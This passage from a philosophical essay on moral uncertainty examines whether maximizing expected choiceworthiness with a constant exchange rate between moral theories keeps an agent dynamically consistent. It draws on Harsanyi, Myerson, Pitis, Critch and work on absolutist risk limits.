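Suppose Alice will receive exactly one of several pieces of news, E₁, E₂ and so on, and will then make a choice. A plan *p* specifies an option pⱼ for each piece of news Eⱼ. Wᵢ(pⱼ) is the choiceworthiness of that option on theory Tᵢ's own scale, and kᵢ is a fixed number that converts the theory's units into a common unit. (With two theories, k₁ is 1 and k₂ is the exchange rate r.) To find the plan's expected choiceworthiness, Alice considers every combination of theory and news, multiplies its probability by the converted value, and adds up the results:

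EC(p) = Σⱼ Σᵢ P(Tᵢ and Eⱼ) × kᵢ × Wᵢ(pⱼ).

The probability that Tᵢ is true and Eⱼ arrives equals the probability of Eⱼ times the probability of Tᵢ given Eⱼ. So she can group the terms by news:

EC(p) = Σⱼ P(Eⱼ) × [Σᵢ P(Tᵢ | Eⱼ) × kᵢ × Wᵢ(pⱼ)].

The expression in square brackets is what Alice will calculate after receiving Eⱼ, because her credence in Tᵢ will then be P(Tᵢ | Eⱼ) and her exchange rates will not have changed. A plan's value is therefore an average of the values she will later assign to its parts, weighted by how likely she is to need each part. If some part were not the best choice after its piece of news, she could replace it with a better one and raise the plan's value without changing the other parts. So the best plan consists of the best choice after each piece of news, and she has no reason to depart from it when the news arrives. In a longer tree, she applies the same argument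 to the last choices first, then works back to the start.

Grouping the same terms by theory proves plan dominance:

EC(p) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × kᵢ × [Σⱼ P(Eⱼ | Tᵢ) × Wᵢ(pⱼ)].

The square brackets contain the plan's expected value conditional on Tᵢ. If another plan did better conditional on every theory, it would have a higher total, so *p* would not be the best plan. Separability holds because neither Alice's credences nor her exchange rates depend on options she can no longer reach.

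The proof requires Alice to update by conditionalization. Suppose she overreacts to the paper in Case Two, and her credence in the view it supports rises to 0.9 when the argument justifies only 0.6. At an exchange rate of one to one, going up scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 and going down scores 4. She goes up at both nodes, which is the dominated plan when judged by her earlier credences.

Each theory must also satisfy expected utility theory, so the value of a risky plan is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results. The value of what Alice does after one piece of news can't depend on what she would have done after another. If a theory valued plans by their worst possible result, she could not split the value of a plan into separate parts for each piece of news. The proof also requires finite expected values.

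### Case Two with a constant rate

In Case Two, the news raises Alice's credence in the supported view to 0.6. Going up is then worth 5 on that view and 1 on the other, and going down is worth 4 on both. With a one-to-one exchange rate between the views, she goes down at both nodes.

Now suppose that one partial unit counts as much as five impartial units. At *a*, going up scores 0.6 × 5 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 15.4, and going down scores 13.6. At *b*, going up scores 0.4 × 5 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 5, and going down scores 10.4. She therefore goes up at *a* and down at *b*. This plan has an expected value of 4.6 if the partial view is true and 2.8 if the impartial view is true. No other plan is better on both views.

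Grouping the terms by news or by theory gives the same total for this plan, 12.9. The first sum is 0.5 × 15.4 + 0.5 × 10.4, and the second is 0.5 × 5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 2.8.

| Impartial units that one partial unit counts for | At *a* | At *b* | Value if the partial view is true | Value if the impartial view is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Down | Up | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Down | Down | 4 | 4 |
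| More than 2 | Up | Down | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Alice would go up at both nodes only if her rate were above 2 at *a* and below 0.5 at *b*. No constant rate meets both conditions, so she avoids the dominated plan even if she picks her rate at random. The rate still greatly affects the outcome, since it determines whose interests she puts first. But even a bad rate leads her to a plan that is at least defensible on one of her theories.

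### Must a consistent agent use a weighted sum?

The proof shows that constant rates are enough for consistency. Some results from welfare economics suggest that they are also close to necessary. The best known is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining different people's preferences.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The lotteries have known probabilities that are the same for everyone. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant. If society must also favour any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, the weights can all be positive.

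The same reasoning works with two moral theories in place of people and Alice's overall ranking in place of society's. Alice is indifferent between options whenever both theories are, so an option's overall value depends only on its value under each theory. If Alice tosses a fair coin to decide between two options, expected utility theory implies that the toss's value under each theory is the average of the two options' values under that theory. Its overall value is likewise the average of their overall values. With a biased coin, these averages are weighted by the probabilities. Only linear functions preserve averages in this way, so overall value must be a weighted sum of the two theories' values, plus a constant.

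The theorem doesn't separate credences from exchange rates. If the partial view has six times the weight of the impartial view, Alice might have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 with a rate of 0.25, or credences of 0.5 each with a rate of one sixth. Her choices among lotteries would be the same either way.

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from a condition on when society chooses. His social choice functions select one allocation of utility from each set of possible allocations. The sets are convex, so society can randomize between allocations, and comprehensive, so it can always give someone less. Suppose chance determines which of two sets society will face. Society could choose a plan beforehand, or wait and choose from the set that turns up. Myerson's linearity condition can be read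 as requiring both methods to give each person the same expected utility. A function is Pareto optimal if it never selects an allocation when another would be better for everyone. Myerson proved that any linear, Pareto optimal function must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a weighted sum.

A second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that planning ahead give everyone at least as much as waiting would. Myerson proved that a function satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and the independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

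An agent whose rule for combining theories satisfies concavity but not linearity can still violate plan dominance. Suppose Alice compares the theories' values directly and maximizes the lower of the two. A coin toss will give her one of two dilemmas. In one, she can choose an option worth 10 on the partial view and 0 on the impartial view, or a compromise worth 3 on both. In the other, the 10 and the 0 are swapped. Planning ahead, she would reject both compromises, because the uneven options together average 5 on each view. But once the coin has landed, she takes the compromise and gets 3. Her rule satisfies concavity here because planning is better than waiting on both theories, and for the same reason she violates plan dominance when she waits. Linearity rules out this gap between planning and waiting, and it leaves only the weighted sum.

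Not everyone accepts that overall rankings should satisfy expected utility theory. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society might reasonably prefer tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a benefit over giving it to one of them outright. Someone could likewise think it fairer to toss a coin between two moral theories than to follow either. On a weighted sum, the toss can never be better than both of its results. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that theories, unlike people, have no claim to fair treatment. Preferring the toss for its fairness would also make it hard for Alice to keep to her plan. If she prefers a toss to dinner and the coin selects dinner, she will want to toss again, unless having already tossed changes how she values the dinner.

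### When the theories expect different news

Harsanyi's theorem is harder to apply when people disagree about probabilities. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework, lotteries have given probabilities, while in Leonard Savage's, each person has their own. Mongin and Pivato (2018) argue that aggregation theorems like Harsanyi's do not extend well to Savage's framework. Because economists treat that framework as canonical, Mongin and Pivato think this calls into question any use of the theorems, not only their use in defending utilitarianism.

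The difficulty starts with the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Mongin and Pivato distinguish an ex ante version, which concerns preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, from an ex post version, which concerns preferences afterwards. Suppose two football fans each want to bet £10 on their own team because they believe it has an 80% chance of winning. Their ex ante preferences are unanimous, but only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. A planner with her own probabilities may see no value in the bet.

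Alice's theories can look like the two fans, but in her case nobody is wrong about the odds. If the news in Case Two raises her credence to 0.8, each theory favours going up at both nodes, because the argument is more likely to support a theory if that theory is true. An 80% chance of supportive news given either theory is consistent with Alice's belief that the two arguments are equally likely. Both conditional probabilities come from her single set of credences, not from two people with different opinions.

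The news may also change how Alice ranks the same outcomes, because it is evidence about what matters. In Savage's framework, a person's utilities usually stay the same in every state of the world, which is partly why the social problem is so hard. A morally uncertain agent has no reason to accept that restriction. So Mongin and Pivato's objection is a reason not to apply Harsanyi's conclusion directly to moral uncertainty. It doesn't undermine the consistency proof, which doesn't assume that conclusion.

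In 2020, Stefan Riedener applied a variation of Harsanyi's theorem to moral uncertainty. On Gustafsson's rough summary, an agent can derive exchange rates between theories from her judgements of overall moral value given her uncertainty, provided those judgements meet three conditions. First, they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Second, they treat two options as equally good overall if the options are equally good on every theory she has credence in. Third, they treat one option as better overall than another if it is at least as good on every such theory and better on at least one. Her judgements then have a unique expected-utility representation, from which she can derive the exchange rates.

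### Where does the rate come from?

On this approach, Alice can start without an exchange rate. If she is sure that splitting her £20 equally is best given her credences, she is committed to a rate between 0.15 and 0.6, which she can then use in cases where she has no firm view.

Gustafsson objects that many sets of overall judgements satisfy the axioms. If Alice had been sure about nets instead, she would have been just as consistent, with a different rate. Choosing between those sets of judgements seems as arbitrary as choosing a rate directly. He also reports William MacAskill's objection that a rule for moral uncertainty should produce such judgements rather than require them. A defender can answer that people often use clear cases to settle unclear ones, but this won't help someone who has no clear cases.

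Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two difficulties. Theories may have such different conceptions of choiceworthiness that comparing them makes no sense. Even theories that share a conception, as two versions of prioritarianism might, lack a common unit.

The proposed remedy replaces the theory's own numbers with how much the agent would desire each option, supposing that the theory is true. She can compare these desires because they are all hers, though they may reflect a compromise between morality and her other interests. Makins accepts that rationality in this sense doesn't require any particular degree of moral conscientiousness. Someone who would care little about strangers even if the impartial view were true could therefore spend the whole £20 on dinner without being irrational. This leaves much of the original question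 unanswered for a person who wants to know what a conscientious agent would do. The consistency proof also applies only if the agent's suppositional desires stay the same, since the exchange rate changes if they change between morning and evening.

Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, offer a different response to arbitrariness. They hold that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible preference. If many exchange rates are permissible, Alice doesn't need to show that hers is the only correct one, but she does need to keep it. If she could pick a new permissible rate at every node, she might use 5 at *a* and one fifth at *b*, and would go up at both. Each choice would be permissible, but together they would form a dominated plan. Keeping one rate doesn't violate separability, because the rate is part of how she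 values outcomes rather than something derived from unavailable options.

### Amplified theories

Another proposal is that a single universal scale, independent of the moral theories, measures choiceworthiness for all of them, as kilograms measure both feathers and lead. Baker reports that MacAskill and colleagues defend this account. If it is right, the exchange rate is a fact and Alice doesn't have to invent one.

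Gustafsson accepts the scale for the sake of argument but finds arbitrariness in how one divides credence between a theory and its amplified variants. One theory is an amplified variant of another if its values equal the other's multiplied by a constant greater than 1, with or without an added constant. For example, two versions of utilitarianism could rank all options the same way and agree on the ratios between differences in value, while one makes every difference ten times as large. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally. It is hard to see how any argument could support one over the other, so there seems to be no reason to divide one's credence between them in any particular way.

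Suppose Alice divides her 0.4 credence in the impartial view between a quiet version, with a rate of 0.1, and an amplified version, with a rate of 1. Her choice then depends on how she divides it, just as it depended before on the arbitrary rate. If 95% goes to the quiet version, the average rate is 0.145 and she should have dinner. With an even split, the average is 0.55 and she should choose half and half. If 90% goes to the amplified version, the average is 0.91 and she should buy nets.

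Amplified versions of a theory could even prevent an agent from having an exchange rate. If she gave a credence of 1/2 to a version amplified twofold, 1/4 to one amplified fourfold, 1/8 to one amplified eightfold, and so on forever, each version would add 1 to the average amplification, making it infinite.

The objection is less damaging for dynamic consistency, though, than it looks. If there can be no argument for one version over another, anything Alice learns about the impartial view will raise or lower her credence in all its versions by the same proportion. The average rate then stays constant, even if it was arbitrary to begin with, so the guarantee still holds.

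The result would be different if news could also carry information about the amplification. Suppose the paper in Case Two also reveals that the view it supports is amplified threefold and the other is unamplified. Alice's effective rate is then 3 at *a* and one third at *b*, so she goes up at both nodes. She planned this from the start, so she is dynamically consistent. But if the partial view is true in some version, going up at both nodes is worth 3.4 and going down is worth 4, and the same holds for the impartial view. She therefore satisfies plan dominance only if the amplified and unamplified versions count as separate theories. Her plan is then better according to the amplified partial view, because conditional on that view she is certain to reach *a*, where going up is better.

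Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected choiceworthiness might still be the best approach, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary, because a constant exchange rate gives an agent's choices a structure that other rules lack. Evidence eventually overrides most arbitrary priors, but on Gustafsson's argument it could never override an arbitrary exchange rate. This weakens the defence that people have to start with some prior credences about everything else too.

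### Domination by high-stakes theories

A constant rate doesn't limit how much a single theory can influence the result. Suppose Alice uses a rate of 0.1, at which dinner is her best option, with a score of 6. She then considers an austere theory on which eating out at all while others go hungry is worth −100,000 in partial units. She gives it a credence of only 0.001, but it lowers the scores of dinner and of half and half by 100 points each, so she must now buy nets. She will carry out this plan and never pay to bind herself, so she is dynamically consistent, but this doesn't protect her from the fanaticism that normalization prevents.

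Makins calls this swamping and describes it as the downside of the rule's sensitivity to stakes. People wear seatbelts although they probably won't crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine may still avoid it in case it is seriously wrong. A rule that gives weight to unlikely but serious wrongs can't exclude an unlikely theory just because its stakes are large. On Makins's own proposal, the agent's desires needn't grow in proportion to the numbers a theory assigns, so an extreme theory may have only a modest influence.

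Infinite values cause further problems. Baker points out that many agents will have some credence in a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some in another on which it is infinitely bad. The option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined. Even if all the infinities are positive, the consistency proof fails, because it assumes that improving one part of a plan raises the plan's total value. If one branch already has infinite value, a better choice on another branch doesn't increase the total. Alice could therefore judge a plan best even though it includes a terrible choice after some piece of news.

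Baker discusses a proposal by Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio to use surreal numbers, in which adding one to an infinite number makes it larger. This would restore the replacement step, but a small chance of an infinite value would still outweigh any finite value. The agent could instead maximize the probability of an infinite gain minus the probability of an infinite loss. Baker objects that she might then have to accept almost certain extreme suffering for a tiny chance of an infinite gain, instead of an enormous finite good for sure.

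MacAskill and colleagues reply that extreme values also cause trouble under ordinary factual uncertainty. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral theories too. In Pascal's Mugging, for example, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for one's wallet. Someone whose utility has an upper limit can refuse, because no reward could be worth enough to her to make up for how unlikely she is to receive it.

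According to Baker, this solution doesn't carry over, because Alice can limit her own utility but can't limit the values in someone else's theory. Total utilitarianism sets no upper limit on value, and a bounded version of it is a rival theory. As long as she has any credence in the unbounded version, its stakes can dominate those of the other theories. One might object that a moral theory's values are the utilities it would be fitting for her to adopt, and that rational utilities are always bounded. Baker answers that an agent who is genuinely uncertain about morality can't rule out every unbounded theory. It also seems reasonable to value each extra day of happy life as much as the one before.

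Alice could cap the numbers herself, but then she would lose the guarantee. Suppose she counts any outcome worth more than 100 on a theory as worth exactly 100. She can choose either an outcome worth 100 on every theory or a gamble with an even chance of 300 or nothing on every theory. The gamble is worth 150 on each theory, but only 50 with the cap. She therefore takes the sure outcome, although the gamble is better on every theory she has credence in.

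### Theories that only rank options

To calculate expected choiceworthiness, Alice needs numbers whose differences are meaningful. Makins's example of a theory without such numbers is the Ten Commandments, which forbid and require certain acts but supply neither values nor a complete ordering. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish theories that order all options from those that leave some pairs incomparable. If a theory only orders the options, any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. The values 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 1,000, 2 and 1, so the differences have no fixed size and no exchange rate can be stable.

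Some theories that seem only to rank options also rank lotteries over those options, which shows how far apart the options are in value. Suppose the partial view treats a certain half-and-half split as exactly as good as an 80% chance of dinner and a 20% chance of nets. If dinner is worth 10 and nets 0, the split must be worth 8. This method works for any theory whose ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It doesn't work for a list of commandments, which has no such ranking.

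Defenders of the rule mostly accept this limit. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness only when all the theories have meaningful gaps and comparable units. MacAskill and colleagues use different rules for different kinds of information, such as the Borda rule when theories only rank options. This gives Alice an answer in more cases, but it does not protect her as a constant rate would, because the Borda rule violates plan dominance in Case Two. Changing rules could also cause further reversals. If Alice plans with the Borda rule and then reads an argument that eliminates the last of her theories that only rank options, she would switch to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which may favour a different course.

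### Côté's impossibility results

Côté (2023) presents a more fundamental challenge in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. More generally, Côté argues that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

If this is right, switching to the Borda rule or My Favourite Theory doesn't avoid the problem, since the general result covers them too. Some calculations still work. Alice's sums, for example, are well defined because she considers two theories with stated values and a stated rate. But the rule may not work for an agent who is open to anything that counts as a moral theory.

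A defender could therefore limit the rule to a shortlist of theories that an agent takes seriously. No published reply of this kind has been found. But Alice would need a reason to give every other theory a credence of exactly zero, and the fact that the calculation would otherwise break down isn't enough. She may also come across a convincing theory that was never on her list. She couldn't use conditionalization to set her credence in it, because she had no earlier credence in it to update. Abandoning her plan then wouldn't make her dynamically inconsistent, since the plan didn't cover such a discovery, but she couldn't use a constant rate between her old theories to compare them with the new one.

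## What if the theories themselves treat time and risk differently?

A constant exchange rate keeps Alice to her plan only if each theory gives an outcome the same value no matter when she evaluates it. A theory that discounts the future gives a benefit more value as it gets closer, because it multiplies the benefit's value by a discount factor for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.5, a benefit one period away counts for half as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit two periods away counts for a quarter.

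Suppose Alice has equal credence in two theories and gives them equal weight. The patient theory has a discount factor of 1, and the impatient theory has a discount factor of 0.5. At time 1 she will fund one of two projects. One produces 10 units of good immediately, and the other produces 12.5 units at time 2.

| Evaluation | 10 units at time 1 | 12.5 units at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient theory, from time 0 | 10 | 12.5 |
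| Impatient theory, from time 0 | 5 | 3.125 |
| Equal weights, from time 0 | 7.50 | 7.81 |
| Patient theory, from time 1 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Impatient theory, from time 1 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Equal weights, from time 1 | 10 | 9.375 |

At time 0 Alice plans to fund the later project, but at time 1 she funds the earlier one. She has learned nothing new, and she still has both options. At both times, the patient theory favours the later project and the impatient theory favours the earlier one. But by time 1 the impatient theory's numbers have doubled. This doesn't change that theory's own ranking, but because Alice keeps the weights fixed, she unintentionally doubles the theory's influence on the weighted sum.

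If she foresees the reversal, she will accept a smaller benefit to prevent it. Suppose she can commit to the later project at time 0, but doing so reduces its benefit to 12.4 units. The commitment scores 7.75, and she expects only 7.50 without it, so she commits. She has then violated plan dominance, because both theories rank 12.4 units at time 2 below the 12.5 she could have had by keeping to her plan without the commitment.

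To avoid this, Alice can halve the impatient theory's weight each period. Equal weights then become 2/3 and 1/3 at time 1, and the later project scores higher, 10.42 to 10. In effect, she still uses the theories' values from time 0, so the consistency proof applies again.

However, the impatient theory's weight keeps shrinking, to 1/5 at time 2, 1/9 at time 3 and less than 0.1% at time 10. The patient theory soon decides almost everything, although Alice still thinks the impatient theory has a 50% chance of being correct. At time 0, the impatient theory itself supports giving up this later influence, because under that theory a benefit at time 10 is worth less than a thousandth of the same benefit now.

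Whether this is a problem depends on where the discounting starts. If the impatient theory discounts from a fixed date, benefits at time 10 have little value on that theory, and Alice is representing it correctly. If it discounts from whenever the agent acts, then immediate benefits at time 10 count in full, and Alice nearly ignores the theory. She is then letting her valuations at time 0 govern all later choices, which is the kind of authority Gustafsson objected to in resolute choice.

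### Couples, committees and the calendar

Economists have studied the same difficulty in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple who share what they consume and maximize the sum of their utilities. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has 0.8. They choose 10 units today over 15 tomorrow, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both rewards come a day later, they prefer the 15 units, because 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 is more than 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13.

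Jackson and Yariv call this a present bias, and they show that a weighted sum of utilities always produces it when discount factors differ. Their main theorem shows more generally that any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either be time-inconsistent or follow a single member's preferences. The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also reports that non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive decisions. In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

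Jackson and Yariv suggest that the theorem may also apply to one person with several motives, a situation close to Alice's. For her, the dictatorial solution would be My Favourite Theory. If her credences stay fixed, that rule avoids the reversal, but only by ignoring the other theory.

The theorem uses a notion of consistency other than dynamic consistency, so it doesn't rule out Alice fixing the problem by adjusting her weights. Jackson and Yariv's notion requires someone who prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow to also prefer $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101 days. That compares preferences over two pairs of options on one day, whereas dynamic consistency compares preferences over the same options on two days. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which amounts to dynamic consistency, from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same if all the dates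 shift together. The two are indistinguishable for an individual with a single discount factor, but they have very different implications for a group.

With her shrinking weight, Alice has the first property but not the second. She can keep to her plans, but only with a rule that depends on the date. If at time 0 she were offered 10 units immediately or 12.5 units one period later, she would take the 10, because she values the later 12.5 at 9.375. At time 1 she faces the same choice and waits.

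### Rewards that depend on history

The same conflict arises for learning agents. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that either works or plays in each period. Playing is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two objectives, endless play is worth 1.00 and endless work 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is best, at 3.20, while playing twice first is worth 3.18.

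The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the calculation is the same, so it plays again. It plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans by the standard it uses every day. Endless play satisfies plan dominance, because no plan is better for the play objective. But like Alice, the agent would give something up to bind itself.

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general, using four assumptions:

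- The preferences for each objective, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory.
- They are also dynamically consistent, so that the agent ranks two ways of continuing in the same order before and after it takes an action.
- If two prospects are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall.
- The method works for any set of objectives, whatever their discount factors, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

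No method of combining objectives satisfies all four, provided that the agent has at least three policies and none is a random mixture of the other two. Suppose two ways of continuing from tomorrow are equally good on the first theory but differ by one unit on the second. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined values are a weighted sum, so tomorrow the combined difference will be w₂, the second theory's weight. Today, the second theory discounts its unit to γ₂, so the combined difference is w₂ × γ₂. But if the combined preferences are dynamically consistent and have their own discount factor γ, today's difference must also be γ × w₂. So γ equals γ₂. By the same argument with the theories swapped, γ equals γ₁. In Alice's case, the combined discount factor would have to be both 1 and 0.5.

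The proof relies on weights that stay the same whatever has already happened. In the language of reinforcement learning, it assumes that the combined reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis gives up this assumption and updates each weight as follows:

new weight of objective *i* = old weight × γᵢ.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, and Alice changed that ratio when she halved the impatient theory's weight. After one period of play, the procrastinating agent's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before working now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting work at once scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent carries out its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective instead of its whole history. If the discount factors are constant, it could calculate those numbers from the time that has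 passed.

The conflict disappears if all the objectives have the same discount factor, or if there is a correct factor that the agent should apply to all of them. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the proof assumes that the objectives use the same probabilities. The update determines only the ratios between the weights, not the combined discount factor. Pitis treats the choice of that factor as a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

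A larger worry is that the first period's preferences control everything that follows. Pitis considers this a strong case against relying on dynamic consistency over a long horizon, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ ÷ γ) + (1 − η) × starting weight.

Here γ is the combined discount factor, and η, a number from 0 to 1, determines how closely the agent follows its earlier preferences. The agent keeps to its original plan when η is 1 and starts afresh each time when η is 0. If Alice sets γ to 1, she still funds the later project as long as η is above 2/3. When η is 0.9, the impatient theory's share of the weight eventually settles at about 15% instead of falling towards zero.

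In a numerical example, Pitis lets the agent gradually come to value occasional play. With η at 1, it plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 by the first period's standard. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 periods and then plays every tenth period, which is worth 3.105. With η at 0, it plays for the first five periods before settling into the same routine, and the value falls to 2.635. Allowing a little inconsistency lowers the plan's value only slightly in this example, but the agent can no longer be sure it will keep to its plans.

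### Should better predictions earn more influence?

Weights can also shift because people disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The first is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and the second is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

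If the robot splits the cake, each owner gets a utility of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to the first owner when the cake looks red and to the second when it looks green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. In effect, they have made a bet that both expect to win. If the robot maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities with fixed weights, at least one owner expects less than 27, whatever the weights.

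Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if the robot uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner. The robot must also multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has since observed.

Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and the robot receives a signal to which the first owner gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. A second, independent signal with the same probabilities would make the ratio 16 to 1. If the owners had the same beliefs, both weights would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would never change. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive Harsanyi's fixed weights from the general result as this special case. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for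 Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a simple environment.

The result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It also leaves the starting weights open, and Critch points out that a robot that serves only one owner is Pareto optimal too. Commitment is also a problem, because once the cake turns out to look green, the first owner would prefer to go back to splitting it. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts depend on people upholding them after they have lost the bet.

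### From people to moral theories

Moral theories usually include no forecasts, so they give no basis for a bet about the colour of a cake. Suppose two theories, each with a credence of 1/2, replace the two owners, and the values stay the same. If the colour has nothing to do with which theory is correct, Alice gives red the same probability under both. At even odds, following the colour is worth 15 on each theory and splitting the cake is worth 20, so she should split it. Nothing she learns about the colour should change the weights she gives the theories.

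The result does hold when Alice's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other. Suppose one theory treats generosity as a virtue partly because it makes the giver's life go better, and the other doesn't link the two. Alice gives a survey an 80% chance of finding that generous people are happier if the first theory is correct, and a 20% chance if the second is. If the survey finds this, her credences in the theories should move from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The calculation is the same as for the robot's owners, but Alice is simply conditionalizing on the survey result. Her exchange rate stays constant, so the consistency proof covers the change.

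In his proof, Critch treats the owners' disagreement as if it were one agent's uncertainty. He introduces an imaginary coin that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct, with the owners' weights as the odds. Critch regards this coin as a fiction when the owners are two people with different goals, but something like it may be real for Alice, because she doesn't know which theory is correct and the answer may be linked to the facts. Suppose the colour of the cake were evidence about which theory is correct, with a 90% chance of red on one theory and 10% on the other. Following the colour would then be worth 27 on each theory, and splitting the cake would violate plan dominance.

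According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abelard Podgorski makes a related argument against the view that an agent's moral beliefs are irrelevant to what she ought to do. When moral and factual beliefs are not independent, that view sometimes recommends acts that are certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

Alice must not apply the update twice. If she conditionalizes on the survey and then rewards the first theory for its successful prediction, the ratio of her weights will be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Like her overreaction to the paper in Case Two, this can lead her to follow a dominated plan.

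Critch's result can also matter for moral theories when a machine's credences represent shares of public support, as in the model of Szabo and Modgil. The theories' supporters may well make different forecasts, and they could agree in advance to shift influence towards whoever predicts better. But the machine would then be settling bets between them, and a supporter's skill at forecasting the weather, say, is no evidence for her moral views.

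### Duties with a risk limit

In the discounting example, Alice would have kept to her plan if she had been certain of any one of the theories. With some theories, an agent can't keep to her plan even when she is certain of the theory. An absolute prohibition on killing innocent people has to allow some risk, because even driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian. On one proposal, an act is permissible only if its risk of violating the prohibition is below a limit, such as 5%.

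Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object that such limits give conflicting verdicts on sequences of acts. In their case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. Alice has a rifle and can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Under her theory, she must kill culpable aggressors to save others, but must never kill anyone who threatens others innocently.

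Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. This is below the 5% limit, so the theory permits each shot considered alone. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above the limit, so the theory prohibits shooting both.

A defender of the limit can reply that Alice should assess each shot separately, so she may fire both. But if she has only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it, this single act carries the whole 7.84% risk, so the theory prohibits it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether she may shoot both skiers.

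Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each potential victim rather than to each act. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongfully killed, so Alice may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Michael Huemer and, in a later paper, Jackson and Smith respond that the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer adds that, under such a rule, it is better to expose many people to risks just below the limit than one person to a risk just above it, even if exposing the many makes it almost certain that someone will suffer serious harm.

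Applying the limit to a whole life would remove the conflict between single acts and sequences, but it would prohibit far too much. If each drive has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing an innocent person, someone who drives once a day would exceed a 5% limit after about fourteen years.

Learning whether the first skier was innocent doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose Alice plans to shoot the first skier, find out whether he was innocent, and shoot the second only if the first was guilty. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04, which is again 7.84%, so the limit rules out this plan at the start. If she shoots the first skier anyway and learns that he was guilty, the second shot carries only a 4% risk, and the theory now requires it. The verdict on the second shot has changed even though the plan already allowed for this news.

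This can't happen under expected utility theory, and the encyclopedia describes ways to represent the prohibition within that theory. One gives avoiding violations priority over everything else, but then any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any sacrifice. Another puts an upper limit on the value of saving lives. If saving any number of people is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, Alice may never knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but she may accept up to a 10% risk of doing so to save enough people.

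With an upper limit, each additional rescue eventually adds less value. Suppose saving ten people is worth 60 and saving twenty is worth 75. Shooting one skier then scores 60 − 40 = 20, but shooting both scores 75 − 80 = −5. Alice should shoot one and stop. She will keep to this plan only if she counts the first rescue when she considers the second skier. If she started counting afresh, the second shot would also score 20. Counting the first rescue doesn't violate separability, because it has already happened rather than being an option she has lost.

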